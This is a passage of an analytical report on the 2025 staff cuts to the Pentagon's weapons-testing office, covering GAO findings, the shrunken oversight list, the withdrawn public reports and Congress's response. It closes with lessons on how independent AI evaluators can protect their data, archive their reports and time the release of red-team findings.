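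In 2011 DOT&E reviewed 67 major programmes that had suffered long delays or large cost increases. Most had performed badly in tests, and only a few had fallen behind because of difficulties in running the tests. Bad results therefore do delay programmes quite often. But the review covered only programmes in trouble, so it left out any that went ahead on schedule despite bad results.

The Pentagon often seems to continue with a system after a bad test report. The test office found fewer than half of the systems in its nine-year record suitable, and the Pentagon cancelled only a small fraction of the others. The rest were not necessarily overrides, because in many cases the managers repaired the fault or commanders preferred a flawed new system to a worse old one.

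An auditor could estimate, with fairly little work, how often pressure to deploy overrode bad test results. They could draw at random 40 bad reports on systems that were deployed anyway, read the papers behind each decision and classify the main reason for going ahead. If pressure was the main reason in 20 of the 40, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the true share would run from about 35 to 65 per cent. That would be enough to reject both the claim that pressure is almost always the main reason and the claim that it hardly ever is. The auditor would also need a separate sample of systems deployed without a test, since these have no test report.

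The count would be harder for AI, because a company that drops a model before announcing it seldom tells anyone. Outsiders see most rushed launches but few cancelled ones, so companies may look more reckless than they are. A developer could correct this by publishing how many releases it planned each year, how many its testers advised against, and what it did in each case.

Until someone makes such counts, it is too strong to say that pressure to deploy "routinely" overrides testing. The cases do show that it has done so in different armed services, in two countries and over several decades, and that new leaders and new rules did not always prevent it. They also show that officials who stop a purchase usually do so early, while the legislature still holds most of the money.

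## The cuts to the Pentagon's test office since 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum that cut most of the test office's staff. It did not change the office's legal independence or duties, which only Congress can change.

### The memorandum

Hegseth's orders are in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). The office had to stop any work that was redundant or not required by law. It could keep 30 civilians, at most one of them from the Senior Executive Service (the government's top civilian grades), and 15 military staff. All other civilians would receive dismissal notices within seven days and go on leave. Purchasing officials also had seven days to end all contractor support, and the office had to wait 60 days before asking for any of it back. Hegseth also made Carroll Quade, a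 Navy testing official, acting director.

The memorandum justifies the cuts by saying that an internal review found functions that hindered the rapid delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Global Defence Technology's *Test subject Pentagon cuts target ODOT&E* puts the office's fiscal 2025 funding at about $350 million, so the claimed saving was about six-sevenths of its budget. When the magazine asked what the review had concluded, a defence official referred it to the memorandum. The Pentagon later acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, had been involved in the review.

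Hegseth did not list the functions he wanted to end. The office does run some programmes under a departmental directive rather than a statute, including one that studies how to reduce aircraft losses in combat and another that supplies testers with intelligence on enemy weapons. These programmes can still be useful even though the law doesn't require them. For example, testers can't build a realistic jammer without knowing what the enemy's jammers do.

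### How many people left

The reported size of the cut ranges from about half to about three-quarters, depending on who is counted. GAO counts authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30, a cut of about three-quarters. Only 106 of the 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports a fall from about 94 staff to 46, or about half. The 46 are 30 civilians, a senior executive and 15 military staff. Neither count includes the contractors, whom the magazine puts at between 100 and 200.

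The office regained some of its lost posts and had 45 authorised civilian posts by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). It still had 45 in January 2026. GAO's figures show where these posts were.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
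| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The rows for May add up to only 89 posts. Some of the remaining 37 may have been in the two directorates that the reorganisation abolished, one for networks, space and missile defence and the other for policy and emerging technologies. Cyber assessment had recovered nearly all its posts by January, but land warfare, previously the largest area, had 5 of its original 19.

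### What GAO found

GAO reported on the reorganisation on 30 June 2026. The office's action officers, who follow individual weapons programmes, told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. They mentioned electronic warfare as a particular gap. In fiscal 2024 the office had about two programmes on its oversight list for every authorised civilian post. It later had 173 programmes and 45 posts, or nearly four programmes per post, and had also lost contractors who used to help.

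The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation, kept the office's central store of test data under contract. When contractor support ended, work on this contract stopped, and the action officers lost access to the data for about two months while they were trying to take over their former colleagues' programmes. They also lost some of their secure rooms for classified work. Hegseth may not have intended these effects.

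The reorganisation removed the deputy directors, and action officers took over their duties on top of their own work. The deputies had ranked roughly equal to a two-star general, which mattered because the office often has to tell a general that a test was too easy. The deputies were also career officials who stayed when directors and presidents changed. The current director told GAO that the office was trying to turn the deputy jobs into senior supervisory posts at a lower grade.

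The office kept working. In fiscal 2025 it approved 28 test strategies and master plans and published 43 reports, according to DOT&E, and Quade wrote that it had kept its objectivity and independence. But Hegseth signed the memorandum about two-thirds of the way through that fiscal year, so these totals are weak evidence of what the smaller office can do. In one known case, the cuts left the office with too few people to observe the cyber assessment of the Pentagon's office software.

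GAO found a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not find a weapon that had failed in the field because of the cuts. Its finding rests partly on interviews with action officers, who have an interest in a larger office, although the staffing figures and the loss of data support what they said. The lack of a confirmed failure after one year isn't very reassuring, because an undocumented fault may stay hidden until a war.

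### A shorter oversight list

The office's oversight list held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in one year. The office's annual report confirms that 173 programmes were left on 30 September 2025, although Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the removals. POGO reports a fall from 251 to 152. Its final figure may be lower because the 173 includes programmes that the office oversees only for live-fire testing.

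Of the 92 missing entries, some were for programmes that had finished testing or that the Pentagon had cancelled. The office merged several others to match the way it was already overseeing them, and removed others because it decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The 92 entries are therefore not a count of programmes that the office abandoned for lack of staff. Under its criteria, a programme belongs on the list if it is expensive enough, if Congress or the department takes a strong interest in it, or if it provides a critical capability in war.

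These criteria leave room for judgement, and an office with a third of its former posts has a reason to decide that a programme doesn't need its oversight. POGO points out that the items removed included operational testing of the Army's new rifle. The Army can still test the rifle itself, but the office, which was created partly because of the M16, won't provide a second opinion.

### Reports behind a login

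On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. Readers now need a Common Access Card, the Pentagon's identity card for staff and some contractors. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story, attributes the order to Amy Henninger, the office's new director.

The Pentagon blamed AI, which officials said adversaries could use to combine separate unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* The concern is reasonable. An analyst could always read 25 reports and note every weakness of one radar, but AI can do this for every weapon with very little effort.

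The risk of foreign intelligence services reading the reports is a better reason to be careful with future reports than to hide old ones, which those services have had years to copy. On 17 August, POGO could still open many of the old files on the Pentagon's site by typing in their addresses, and it then published copies. An official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether later reports would be public.

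The removal also appears to break the law. Section 139 requires the director to give Congress a version of the report that needs no protection, and POGO cites another statute that requires the Pentagon to post its mandatory reports to Congress on a public website. Neither statute has an exception for facts that are sensitive only when combined.

The Pentagon has restricted the reports before. At one time it kept the annual report off its public website but gave printed copies to journalists and members of the public, according to the Center for Public Integrity. More recently, the test office produced a second, non-public version for Congress that contained some of the findings. Inside Defense reports that the office returned to a single public report the following year, after criticism from lawmakers and the press.

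### How Congress responded

In the defence act for 2026, Congress added a sentence to section 139 requiring the secretary to request "sufficient" money for the director to carry out the office's duties. The administration then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027. Because the law doesn't define "sufficient", the secretary can argue that a third of the old budget is enough. Congress also told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected its testing work, but that report was overdue by May 2026.

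On 12 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth asking him to reverse the cuts and restore the reports. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), set a deadline of 26 August and contains 26 questions, including what analysis supported the $300 million saving and whether arms companies had helped choose the programmes dropped from the oversight list. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), published five days after the deadline, mentions no reply. Warren and Norcross were in the minority in both houses, so they had little power to compel answers.

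### The case for the cuts

The Pentagon first argues that the office duplicated work the armed services already do. This is partly true, but some of the overlap is deliberate, because the office exists to check the services' verdicts. Officials who spoke to CNN similarly described the office as the only independent auditor of equipment for all the services. Warren and Norcross also refer to cuts in the services' own testing, which would leave less work to duplicate.

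Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who had earlier run weapons buying for the whole Pentagon, made a more modest version of the argument. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown over the years, that it was burdensome, and that scaling it back might make some sense. He also valued it as an honest broker in Congress. William LaPlante, who held the Pentagon's top purchasing job under President Biden, opposed the cuts and said the department needs the office's independent view. Both men's views carry weight because the office's reports had sometimes made their own work harder.

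Hegseth made his most ambitious argument in a November 2025 speech. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, meaning that the Pentagon should accept more failed or flawed purchases so that troops get new weapons sooner. This can be right in urgent cases, as it was with the mine-resistant vehicles sent to Iraq.

A fault that nobody finds before a weapon is fielded becomes an operational risk for the soldiers who use it. Hegseth could have accepted more risk without cutting the testers, since he could already approve production despite a bad test report. Cutting them leaves such faults in place and makes commanders less likely to learn of them.

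Some critics suspect the cuts had another motive. The memorandum came about a week after President Trump formally announced Golden Dome, a very expensive missile defence system that is likely to face difficult tests. "No testers, no failures," said Greg Zacharias, the test office's former chief scientist. The Pentagon denied any connection, and the critics have offered little evidence beyond the timing.

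### Does testing cause delay?

For decades, legislators and officials have accused the office of slowing programmes. A bill to abolish it failed in the mid-1990s, as did a later proposal to require the director to ensure that testing did not delay programmes unnecessarily. Defense Daily's *Gilmore* describes the House Armed Services Committee returning to the subject as part of its purchasing reforms, while Michael Gilmore, then the director, insisted that testers could not give up rigour to save time and money.

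The dispute is partly about what counts as a delay caused by testing. Suppose a test takes three months and reveals a fault in a missile's fuse that takes nine months to fix. The programme manager sees a delay of a year, but only the first three months were spent on testing, and the rest went into fixing the fuse. Without the test, the missile would have reached the troops a year earlier with a bad fuse.

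Much of the available evidence suggests that faults in the weapons cause more delay than testing does. In the office's 2011 review of troubled programmes, bad test results were far more common than difficulties in running the tests. The office was judging its own work, but GAO, an outside source, also noted in its December 2025 review of test policy that programmes had named problems discovered in testing as a contributor to delays. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* identifies immature technology as an obstacle to delivering weapons quickly. Such technology takes time to fix whether testers or soldiers discover the problem.

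Testing does add some delay. Testers wait for ranges, negotiate with contractors for data and sometimes take far too long to write reports, as they did with the military's billing software. These are good reasons to reform the process. The Defense Science Board (2024) recommended moving from tests tied to purchasing decisions towards continuous testing. But that requires following a system throughout its life, which is difficult for an office with fewer testers.

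The cuts could even slow programmes down, because those on the list still need the director to approve their test plans. If one action officer now has four plans to read instead of two, some programmes will probably wait longer. Taking programmes off the list avoids this delay, but those programmes then lose the office's second opinion.

None of these studies compares similar programmes with and without the office's oversight. Now that the oversight list is shorter, researchers could match programmes that left it for reasons other than cancellation or finished testing with similar ones that stayed, then compare their schedules and the faults found after fielding. The two groups would still differ, since the office presumably kept the programmes that worried it most.

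### What held and what gave way

By law, Hegseth could not abolish the test office, take away the director's power to approve test plans or let a major weapon enter full production without a report. The office still sent its annual report to Congress, on 13 March 2026, and GAO could investigate the cuts because it works for Congress. The staff, contractors, senior deputies and public access to the reports had much less protection in practice.

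The law requires publication and adequate funding, yet the reports were taken down and the administration proposed a smaller budget. A legal requirement is harder to ignore when breaking it holds up a programme. Removing 25 annual reports from a website doesn't stop any programme, but the Pentagon can't lawfully approve full production of a new fighter without the director's report, so even officials who dislike the office need it to finish that report.

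A legislature that sets up an AI evaluator should therefore attach consequences to the rules it cares about most. It could forbid the general release of a model until the evaluator's report is public. It could also replace "sufficient" with a number, such as a minimum of 60 technical staff or a budget fixed for five years. The number will become outdated, but a hostile official would have to violate the requirement openly.

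The two months without data show a risk that any evaluator faces. Anthropic, for example, could immediately cut METR's staff off from much of their evidence by ending their access to Anthropic's offices and tools. An evaluator should keep its test results and code on its own computers. If some material is too sensitive to leave the company unencrypted, the company and the evaluator could deposit an encrypted copy with a third party and agree beforehand on who may open it.

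Evaluators should also assume that a web page can disappear. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department removed details of its agreements to test models from Google, xAI and Microsoft from a government website (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). The loss was small because the page described agreements rather than test results. An evaluator could send each report to several libraries and archives on the day of publication, which costs almost nothing and makes later removal largely pointless.

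The Pentagon's argument about combining facts will come up in AI too. A criminal could use a full set of red-team reports to learn which model is easiest to misuse and how. An evaluator could immediately publish its verdict and whether it judged the testing adequate, but withhold the details of an attack for perhaps 90 days while the developer fixes the fault. The legislature should receive everything immediately. If the period were fixed, officials would have to justify any longer secrecy case by case.

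An evaluator can also lose capacity without outsiders noticing, unless it discloses the resulting gaps in its work, as the test office did for the cyber assessment. AI evaluators could publish each year how many technical staff they have, how many models each person covers, and which tests they had to skip.
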